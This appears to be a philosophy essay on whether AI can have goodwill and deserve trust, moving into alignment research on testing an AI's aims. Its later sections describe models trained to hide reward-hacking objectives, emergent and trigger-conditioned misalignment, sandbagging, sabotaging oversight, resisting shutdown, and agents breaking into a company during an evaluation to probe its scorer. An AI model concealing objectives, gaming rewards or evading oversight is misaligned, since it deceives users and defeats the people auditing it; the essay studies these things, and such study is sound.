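- An etiological function comes from a history of success. Knives have this function too, because earlier knives cut well, which benefited people and helps explain why there are still knives. A heart has the function of pumping blood for a similar reason, though nobody designed it.

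When a system's design function conflicts with its etiological function, the etiological function takes priority. The cancer system works as its designers planned, but cancer-detecting systems exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that cannot recognise them is malfunctioning. Simion and Kelp would therefore call it less trustworthy than one that can. To count a machine as trustworthy, they require only that it have functions and be strongly disposed to work as it should.

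This account gives clear results for tumour detectors, where the system's success is also good for the patient. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that it extends beyond such cases. His examples include YouTube's recommender, which is designed to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and the account seems to imply that it would still be perfectly trustworthy.

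Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept most of this. They consider the recommender trustworthy in keeping people watching and untrustworthy in preventing conspiracy theories, which is not one of its functions. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders. Moral rules may require people to change the recommender or stop using it, but Kelp and Simion hold that these rules do not affect how trustworthy it is.

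The reply is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask whether to trust a system. Kelp and Simion can describe how well the recommender does its job. A viewer who worries about it probably doesn't doubt that it can hold their attention, but wants to know whether that is good for them. The ABI model covers that concern separately, under benevolence.

Dong-yong Choi objects that someone disposed to do more than duty requires seems more trustworthy than someone who does only their duty. This matters for benevolence because the mentor in the 1995 paper was not required to help the protégé. Kelp and Simion reply by comparing two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a weekly sticker. Parents may prefer that nursery, but the sticker does not make it more trustworthy. If one nursery instead serves more fruit, it may seem more trustworthy,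 but only because social and moral norms already call for healthy meals.

Stickers are an easy case because they show little concern for any particular child. A nursery worker who notices that one child has stopped eating and phones the parents after her shift may also be going beyond her duties, but parents would reasonably trust her more for it. They would expect her to notice other problems that her job description doesn't cover. *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) reports that Kelp and Simion's general account allows goodwill to strengthen trustworthiness without being essential to it. Benevolence has a similar place in the ABI model.

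The disagreement about betrayal is harder to settle. Kelp and Simion suggest that people can feel betrayed when they were entitled to expect something of the trustee, not just to predict it. Functions create such entitlements, so perhaps AI can betray people. But hearts have functions too, and a patient with an irregular heartbeat has no grounds for complaint against the heart. Kelp and Simion also reply that trust may not require the possibility of betrayal. People say they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's wreck, and believers who trust God do not think God could betray them.

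Kelp and Simion also argue that a theory should allow for trustworthy AI because some systems now diagnose certain cancers better than doctors, and people who don't trust these systems may refuse to use them. This is a reason to tell patients how accurate the systems are, but it does not show that accuracy amounts to trustworthiness. Ryan could also support telling patients this while calling the systems reliable rather than trustworthy.

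In the most recent of these replies, Song and colleagues doubt that present AI has enough agency to hold even the modest obligations Simion and Kelp describe. They judge the whole network around a system, including the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the surrounding laws and institutions. The software has to be reliable, and the people have to act responsibly. Song and colleagues set a minimum for each relevant quality and rank the qualities by priority, instead of combining them into one weighted total. A very accurate system could therefore still fail the assessment because of a company that was indifferent to its users.

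They also want their account to work for traditions with more demanding standards of trustworthiness, such as Confucian thought. Confucian trustworthiness (*xìn*) includes judging whether it is still right to keep a promise, such as a promise to help a friend who turns out to have committed murder. A network can meet this standard through its people even if the software cannot.

Kelp and Simion had already criticised an earlier version of the network account on the ground that a network can treat some group unjustly even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. This is also a problem for Singh and Mayer, who look for benevolence in the technology and the organisation together. A bank with kind staff and accurate software may still treat self-employed applicants badly, so an assessor also has to look at how the staff and software work together.

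### The thermostat's intentions

The second premise, that AI systems have no goodwill, seems obvious for a tumour detector. But people often explain what machines do by what the machines want. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes it as treating a person, animal or artefact as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. People can also predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up or design.

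The usual example, which Singh and Mayer also use, is an old-fashioned thermostat. One can say that the thermostat intends to keep the room at 20 degrees and switches on the heating when it believes the room is colder. The same language can describe faults. If the heating stays on in a hot room, the thermostat may have a false belief because its sensor is broken, or its intention may differ from the owner's because someone changed the setting.

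We can describe a thermostat as wanting a certain temperature without looking inside it, and the predictions we make this way are usually right. But even if we grant it that intention, we have no reason to call it benevolent, because the intention concerns the temperature and not the people in the room. It will heat an empty house just as it heats an occupied one, so assuming that it wants to keep the family warm predicts what it does less well than assuming that it only wants 20 degrees.

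Starke and colleagues use this approach to defend trust in medical AI in *Intentional machines* (2022). They respond to two charges, that trusting AI is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous. Against the first, they argue that AI systems display "technically mediated intentions", so trusting them makes sense. They then divide the question of trust into three parts. Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, who also draw attention to the debt to Dennett, explain what a user would ask under each:

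- Reliability: does the system work under the specified conditions?
- Competence: how well does it perform the particular task?
- Intentions: are the intentions that developers put into the system compatible with those of the person using it?

The intentions in the last question come from the developers. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on diagnosing rare diseases, quotes Starke and colleagues as saying that, in a weaker sense, trust in AI amounts to "indirect trust in the humans related to the technology". They think this is enough to call someone's attitude to medical AI trusting. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* starts from almost the same facts but concludes that talk of trusting AI is a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. The two sides agree that the intentions belong to people and differ mainly over whether to apply the word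 "trust" to the machine as well.

Starke's approach therefore does little to challenge the second premise. If a hospital's scheduling software carries its developers' intention to cut waiting times, any goodwill belongs to the developers. The approach also compares the software's intentions only with those of its user, who may be a hospital manager trying to fill every appointment. The manager's aims may match the developers' exactly, but the comparison omits the different aims of a patient who needs a longer appointment.

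Talk of a machine's intentions can also hide the organisation behind it, as Singh and Mayer warned. Suppose the software keeps giving the patient short appointments. If the receptionist says that "the system wants to keep things moving", the patient may blame the computer and not ask which manager chose the target. Starke and colleagues avoid this by tracing the intentions back to people, but a receptionist who uses the same language may not.

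Dennett came to see danger in machines that people treat as persons. Crooked Timber (2023), a group blog, quotes his warning against "counterfeit people", which he thought could undermine trust much as counterfeit money does. His intentional stance was a method for predicting behavior, and he did not mean that a chatbot is a person if the method works on it.

### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

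A language model gives people more reason to take the intentional stance than a thermostat does. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that such models behave more like agents than tools, because they seem to have concepts and can change their approach to a task after feedback. It concludes that the stance is indispensable in practice for evaluating them. It also argues that models acquire something like beliefs from their training data, since they do not simply copy text from it.

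A description can be indispensable and still be false, as when a chess player says that a simple program "wants" to bring its queen out early. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein therefore look for more than useful predictions. To have beliefs and desires, on their account, a model must have internal states that represent the world and must be disposed to act on them consistently. They argue that language models meet the first requirement under several philosophical theories of representation, but they find the evidence on the second inconclusive.

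Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the common objections that a model cannot represent the world because it has no senses, or because it only reproduces statistical patterns in text. A model that has learned from text alone may still have internal states that correspond to facts and influence what it writes.

The unresolved requirement matters more for benevolence. A model could represent a user's loneliness accurately and in detail without being disposed to do anything about it. Knowing that someone is lonely is also useful for exploiting them. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that some internal states of artificial systems have properties of low-level intentions, because the systems use them to correct their own actions. A robot arm that adjusts its grip on a slipping cup might meet this standard, but wishing well to the person waiting for the cup would require much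 more.

The idea that chatbots play characters creates a further difficulty. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue for it in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of Twenty Questions. One player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can play the part of someone with an object in mind, and give sensible answers, without having settled on any object. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

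A chatbot that seems to care about someone could be playing a part. The same model may comfort a grieving widow in one conversation and write a swindler's lines for a novelist in the next. People play parts too, but a nurse who plays a murderer in a play still cares about her patients the next morning. It is not obvious that a model has any comparable aims that persist across the parts it plays.

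Someone who believes in machine goodwill can answer in two ways. The first answer is that developers train a default character, and if its concern for users persists across conversations and under pressure, that concern is the model's own in every sense that matters, since people's characters also come from outside them, through upbringing and imitation. The second is that goodwill could belong to the character instead of the model, much as a reader can say that a doctor in a novel is kind. The second answer is of little use to someone seeking advice, because a fictional doctor's kindness gives the author no reason to get the medicine right.

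The first answer depends on facts about particular models, which researchers can test. A stable aim would also have to be the right one. A model that consistently aimed for users' approval of its answers would behave like a caring one in most conversations, and would differ mainly when the truth was unwelcome.

### Does caring require feeling?

Ryan would deny that a model cared about its users even if it had a stable aim of doing them good, because it would feel nothing when they suffered or recovered. Several writers on medicine take a similar view. *Why care resists coding* describes care as an embodied, emotional relationship between people who are vulnerable to each other, and argues that current medical AI has no first-person experience to bring to it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* adds that an algorithm can process signs of suffering but cannot perceive it as a call for a response.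 A review of robots in nursing, *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care*, reports that the care ethicist Virginia Held regards nursing as a reciprocal relationship and therefore excludes machines from it.

These writers are right that something is missing if a robot sits beside a dying patient and feels nothing. But care in their sense involves more than benevolence in the ABI model, which requires only that the trustee wants to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit. Philosophers sometimes define goodwill similarly, as caring about another person's interests because they are that person's interests. This definition concerns the structure of someone's motives and does not obviously mention feeling.

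A tired nurse may feel nothing for a patient and still check his drip because he needs it. Most people would say that she is acting for his good. Ryan could reply that she is still capable of feeling for him, and that a machine never is. The example shows that benevolence does not require a feeling on each occasion, but it can't show whether benevolence requires the capacity to feel, because the nurse has that capacity.

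The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "want". If wanting requires that things can go well or badly from one's own point of view, a system without experience wants nothing and cannot be benevolent. If wanting means pursuing an aim flexibly and for its own sake, such a system might be benevolent in a thin sense. That thin sense covers most of what is at stake for someone who needs sound advice about a mortgage, but it may leave out what matters most to someone who wants company.

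### What the answers imply for the word "benevolent"

The two premises give four possible combinations of answers.

| | AI systems can have goodwill | AI systems cannot have goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust requires goodwill** | A system may be benevolent, and must be if it is to deserve trust | No system is benevolent, and people can only rely on it |
| **Trust does not require goodwill** | A system may be benevolent, but could deserve trust without it | No system is benevolent, but some may deserve trust for other reasons |

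Ryan's position is at the top right. Simion and Kelp can accept the bottom right, where an accurate tumour detector is trustworthy although it wishes nobody well. A company that sells such a detector could use their account to call it trustworthy, but not to call it benevolent, because the account drops goodwill from the requirements for trustworthiness.

In the right-hand column, the people behind a system may still be benevolent. Starke and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Singh and Mayer all return to these people in different ways. A clinic may have built a symptom checker because it cares about its patients, even if the program cares about nothing, and a patient can look for evidence of that care in how the clinic handles complaints.

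The left-hand column requires more caution, because even if machines can have goodwill, a particular system may not have it. A system that can have good intentions can presumably also have bad ones, or have good intentions towards its owner but not its user. Someone who defends the thin sense of benevolence would also need to make clear that they mean only that sense, since many users will take the word to mean that the system feels something for them.

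The ABI model is closer to the bottom row because it never made benevolence a strict condition of trust, but it does require volition, which would exclude a machine that people saw purely as a tool. SC 42's wording in TR 24028 doesn't mention what the system wants, so an assessor could call the same system benevolent in any of the four cases.

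## What evidence could show what an AI system is aiming at?

Suppose a video service recommends comedies to a viewer who enjoys them. The recommender may be aiming to find things the viewer likes, or only to keep the viewer watching. Its past recommendations cannot show which, because people tend to watch what they like, so both aims lead to the same choices. The difference might appear only when the service acquires a series that viewers find addictive but do not enjoy.

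A helpful AI system might help because helping is its aim or because helping earns a reward, and its behavior can be the same either way in every case observed so far. Under the 1995 definition, only a system that aims to help could be benevolent, and only if such an aim can count as goodwill.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a real example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies. While researchers trained a program to play, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put it somewhere else, the program ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Fetching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so even a perfect score could not show which of them the program had learned to pursue. Another program, trained with the coin in many positions,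 did fetch it.

### Would it act otherwise?

One way to test whether people are aiming at an outcome is to ask whether they would still act the same way if it were guaranteed. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants but would not want to if they were certain to grow without water, so she waters them to make them grow.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, made this idea precise, and Ward and colleagues revised it for AI systems. Both use causal models, like the researchers who defined harm. In slightly simplified notation, an agent that does a intends the outcomes Y if, for some alternative action a′:

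E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, with Y secured)]

E[U] is the agent's own expected utility. "With Y secured" means that the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have after a, even though the agent does a′ instead. The agent then has no reason to prefer a. Y must also be minimal, meaning that securing only some of its outcomes would still leave the agent a reason to prefer a.

Under the minimality condition, side effects don't count as intended. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

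This is a narrow sense of intention. A lender may know that its loans will ruin some borrowers without intending their ruin, because it would lend just as willingly if they all prospered. A system with no harmful intentions in this sense may still be indifferent to the people it harms.

Ward and colleagues also had to distinguish lucky outcomes from intended ones. Suppose a viewer falls asleep with the video running. The recommender gets its viewing time, but it did not intentionally cause this, because the viewer would have slept through any video. The 2018 definition could count such an outcome as intended if it was the best one possible, even though the recommender could not influence it. The 2024 definition counts only outcomes the agent believes it can affect.

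Applying either definition directly requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to establish for a real AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which the tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with the definition if the agent chooses the best available action in every changed situation and departs from its fallback action only when it gains something.

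### An assistant on commission

An invented example shows how the test works. A student who carries her laptop to lectures asks a shop's AI assistant for advice. The assistant can recommend a light laptop or a heavy one, and it recommends the light one, which suits her and earns the shop a commission from the manufacturer. The heavy one would not suit her and would earn the shop no commission.

The recommendation is good, but the assistant could have made it for the student's sake, for the commission, or for both. A tester can separate these aims by changing one thing at a time. In one test, the tester has the student say that she works only at a desk, so either laptop would suit her. In another, the tester tells the assistant that both manufacturers now pay it, so it earns a commission either way.

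An assistant that gains no more from the light laptop than from the heavy one would be indifferent between them, and might recommend the light one by chance. So suppose the light laptop takes the assistant slightly more work, because it has to check the stock in a second warehouse. An assistant that was indifferent will now recommend the heavy one. The table shows which laptop each kind of assistant would recommend.

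| Situation | Aims only at a good fit | Aims only at the commission | Aims at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the light laptop suits her, and only it pays | Light | Light | Light |
| Both pay, but only the light one suits her | Light | Heavy | Light |
| Both suit her, but only the light one pays | Heavy | Light | Light |
| Both suit her and both pay | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| The light one suits her, but only the heavy one pays | Light | Heavy | Depends on the amounts |

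An assistant that switches its recommendation when both laptops pay a commission was aiming at the commission, while one that switches when both laptops suit the student was aiming at a good fit. The second switch may look odd at first because the assistant now recommends the laptop that pays nothing, but it switches because the student will be well served by either one.

The assistant with both aims switches to the heavy laptop only when the tester secures both outcomes. Suppose a good fit is worth 5 to it, the commission is worth 3, and the extra stock check subtracts 1. The light laptop then scores 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Securing the commission raises the heavy laptop's score from 0 to 3, and securing the fit raises it from 0 to 5, both still below 7. Securing both raises it to 8, so the assistant switches, which shows that it intended both outcomes. Ward and colleagues describe a human equivalent,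 in which Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and no single benefit would have persuaded her.

In the last row, the two aims conflict. The light laptop scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the heavy one 3, so this assistant still serves the student. If the manufacturer of the heavy laptop doubled its commission, that laptop's score would rise to 6 and the assistant would recommend the wrong one. A tester could raise the commission step by step to find the point at which the assistant gives up the student's interests. Knowing that point may be more useful to the student than knowing whether the assistant's motives are pure, since plenty of good human advisers also earn commission.

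An assistant that passes every test in the table for a good fit may still not be benevolent, because it may aim to satisfy the student so that she comes back and spends more. Ward and colleagues deliberately count such intermediate goals as intended. Their example is a robot that intends to acquire coffee beans, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because both help it fetch coffee.

A tester can also check whether the assistant is after future sales, by having the student mention that she is moving abroad and will never use the shop again. If the assistant then stops recommending the laptop that suits her, it was recommending a good fit only to win those sales. If it still recommends the light one, it may be trying to earn a high customer rating, and the tester would have to remove the rating as well. Each test can rule out one rival explanation, but nobody can be sure of having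 listed them all.

### Where the test can mislead

The result depends on which alternatives the tester considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If his alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. Likewise, if every laptop in the shop pays the same commission, an assistant may seem to aim only at a good fit. The tester would also need to include a customer whose old laptop is adequate and see whether the assistant ever recommends buying nothing.

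Linked outcomes can also hide a motive. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student works hard for good grades, which will get her a job, and either reward would be enough to make her study. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so under their definition, in the simplest causal model, she intends to get the grades but not the job. The same could happen if the manufacturer paid commission only on laptops that customers kept. Guaranteeing a good fit would also guarantee the commission, so the assistant with both aims would seem to aim only at the fit. The tester would have to break the link, for example by having the manufacturer pay commission at the time of sale.

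The system must also understand the situation as the tester does. An assistant that overlooked the new commission would recommend the same laptop as before, whatever it was aiming at. Ward and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They asked it to translate a French text explaining how to make an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because its behaviour changed once the user had the knowledge.

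Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it had not intended to teach anyone. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, the test changed the aim it was meant to measure, and GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user after all.

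Another of their tests gave a more natural result. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user medical attention. But a model that aimed only to give answers its developer would approve of might have replied the same way. Testing with a single pair of prompts also relies heavily on judgment, because a model's wording varies and the tester has to decide which changes are meaningful.

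The behavioural test can attribute intentions to very simple things. A thermostat turns off the heating when a stove has already warmed the room, so it passes the test for intending a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, but consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In these examples the tester already suspects a particular motive. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues studied the harder case, in which auditors do not know what to look for. They gave a language model an objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and asked teams of researchers to identify it.

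Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models can be biased, for example by giving higher scores to answers that include irrelevant film recommendations. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit such biases, so its objective was to get high scores from the reward model rather than to give users what they needed.

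Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing about 50 biases, and then on pairs of answers that favoured exploiting them. They left five biases out of the second stage, but the model learned to exploit those as well. A set of separate habits would not explain this, so it is good evidence of a more general aim. However, the documents in the first stage had described all the biases, including those five.

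Three of the four teams in the original audit found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, concludes that success depended heavily on being able to examine samples of that data. Customers and most outside inspectors, like the team that failed, don't have this access.

Four teams are too few to show which methods work best, and people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI investigator that could attempt the same audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.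 The most useful tools were a search of the training data and methods for examining the model's internal states. Anthropic had used this audit while developing the investigator, so the success rates may be lower on unfamiliar cases.

Both audits were easier than an ordinary inspection in one respect, because someone had planted an objective to find. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial chatbot cannot tell whether the chatbot has no hidden aim or the audit missed one.

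### Narrow training, broad hostility

Hostile behaviour can also appear without anyone planning it. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

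*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), gives a rate of about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1. Some smaller models hardly show the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that, of six models trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations, only one became significantly misaligned, at 18 per cent.

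In a control relevant to questions about motive, Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code, but had the users in the examples ask for it for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class. These models did not become broadly hostile in the original tests, although *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they still wrote insecure code about as often. The original examples seemed to come from an assistant that was harming its users, and the educational ones from an assistant that was helping them.

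OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) added another control in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained some copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and others on correct answers to the same kinds of question. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

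Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal states before and after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Increasing it in the original GPT-4o produced hostile answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the answers changed when the researchers changed the feature.

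*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training on different kinds of bad advice shifts models in nearly the same internal direction. They argue that a model learns to be generally bad more easily than it learns to be bad at one thing.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. The model may treat the bad answers as evidence about what kind of character would give them, and then play that character everywhere, or the training may happen to alter parts of the model that also control unrelated behaviour. To test these explanations, Nadaf had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, read identical answers attributed to either a reckless speaker or a careful one, and looked for an existing internal pattern. Blocking this pattern throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern made no difference. Adding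 the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

These results fit the first explanation, since the pattern existed before any bad training. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the blocking may have interfered with learning more generally. Nadaf studied only one model and didn't reproduce the effect of the educational control. The model gave misaligned answers in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of cases after training on the educational versions, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after training on the ordinary insecure code.

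The hostile answers are limited evidence of what a model would do, since a model that praises a dictator might not help one. Wang and colleagues trained models on real programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Those models deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but they did not become broadly hostile.

Emergent misalignment is also a problem for Lee and See's proposal to judge a machine's benevolence by its designers' purpose. A company could train a model for one narrow task, mean no harm, and produce an assistant that is hostile to its users.

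### Weighing the evidence

A model's own statements are the easiest evidence to collect. In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their model would readily explain its objective until they trained it not to. After that, it almost never disclosed the objective, even to a questioner who already knew it, but it exploited the biases as much as before. A denial is therefore weak evidence if a developer may have trained the model to give it.

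A model's confession is better evidence, but it may only repeat something from the training data. In one confession, the model cited a University of Oxford study from the invented documents it was trained on.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can provide evidence of their aims. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for bad answers wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" character. But the written reasoning may leave out influences on the answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies how a suggestion can affect a model's reasoning without the model acknowledging it. Similarly, an assistant could favour the laptop with the higher commission but mention only weight and battery life in its written reasoning.

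Examining a model's internal states can give early warning without relying on what the model writes. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before their tests of the model's answers did. Features are harder to interpret when nobody knows the answer in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active when their model exploited biases, but it also responded to chemistry, and they were unsure whether it would have helped an auditor. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, warns that several internal methods looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were doing so. Finding no toxic persona also would not show that a model cares about its users, because it could be indifferent to them.

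*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct comparison of these methods. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools for examining internal states helped with some models but were less effective overall, and one intended to make models more honest reduced the rate to 22.3 per cent.

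These results favour observing what a model does in many different situations, at least with present tools. But much of the improvement was on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The best tool helped far less with models that had learned from examples, and it gave little advantage with the most thoroughly trained of those.

Tests also have to include the situations in which misalignment appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen in commercial training. When insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but the rate was 25.0 per cent when the researchers asked it to format its answers like computer code. With the same formatting request,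 the rate was still 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code.

The trigger can be unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The models from the educational control were also misaligned when prompts mentioned an educational purpose. A developer who had tested any of these models only on standard questions would have thought it safe.

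Models sometimes recognise tests, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to real use. Records of real use avoid this problem, but nobody has varied the circumstances to tell one motive from another. In August 2026, the research organisation METR had to infer motive from such records after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

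Most users don't have records or training data, but they can still run a crude version of the commission test. The student could tell the assistant that she is going to buy from another shop and ask again which laptop to choose. If it recommends a different one, she has reason to doubt the first answer. If it gives the same answer, she has learned less, because the assistant may not have taken the other shop into account.
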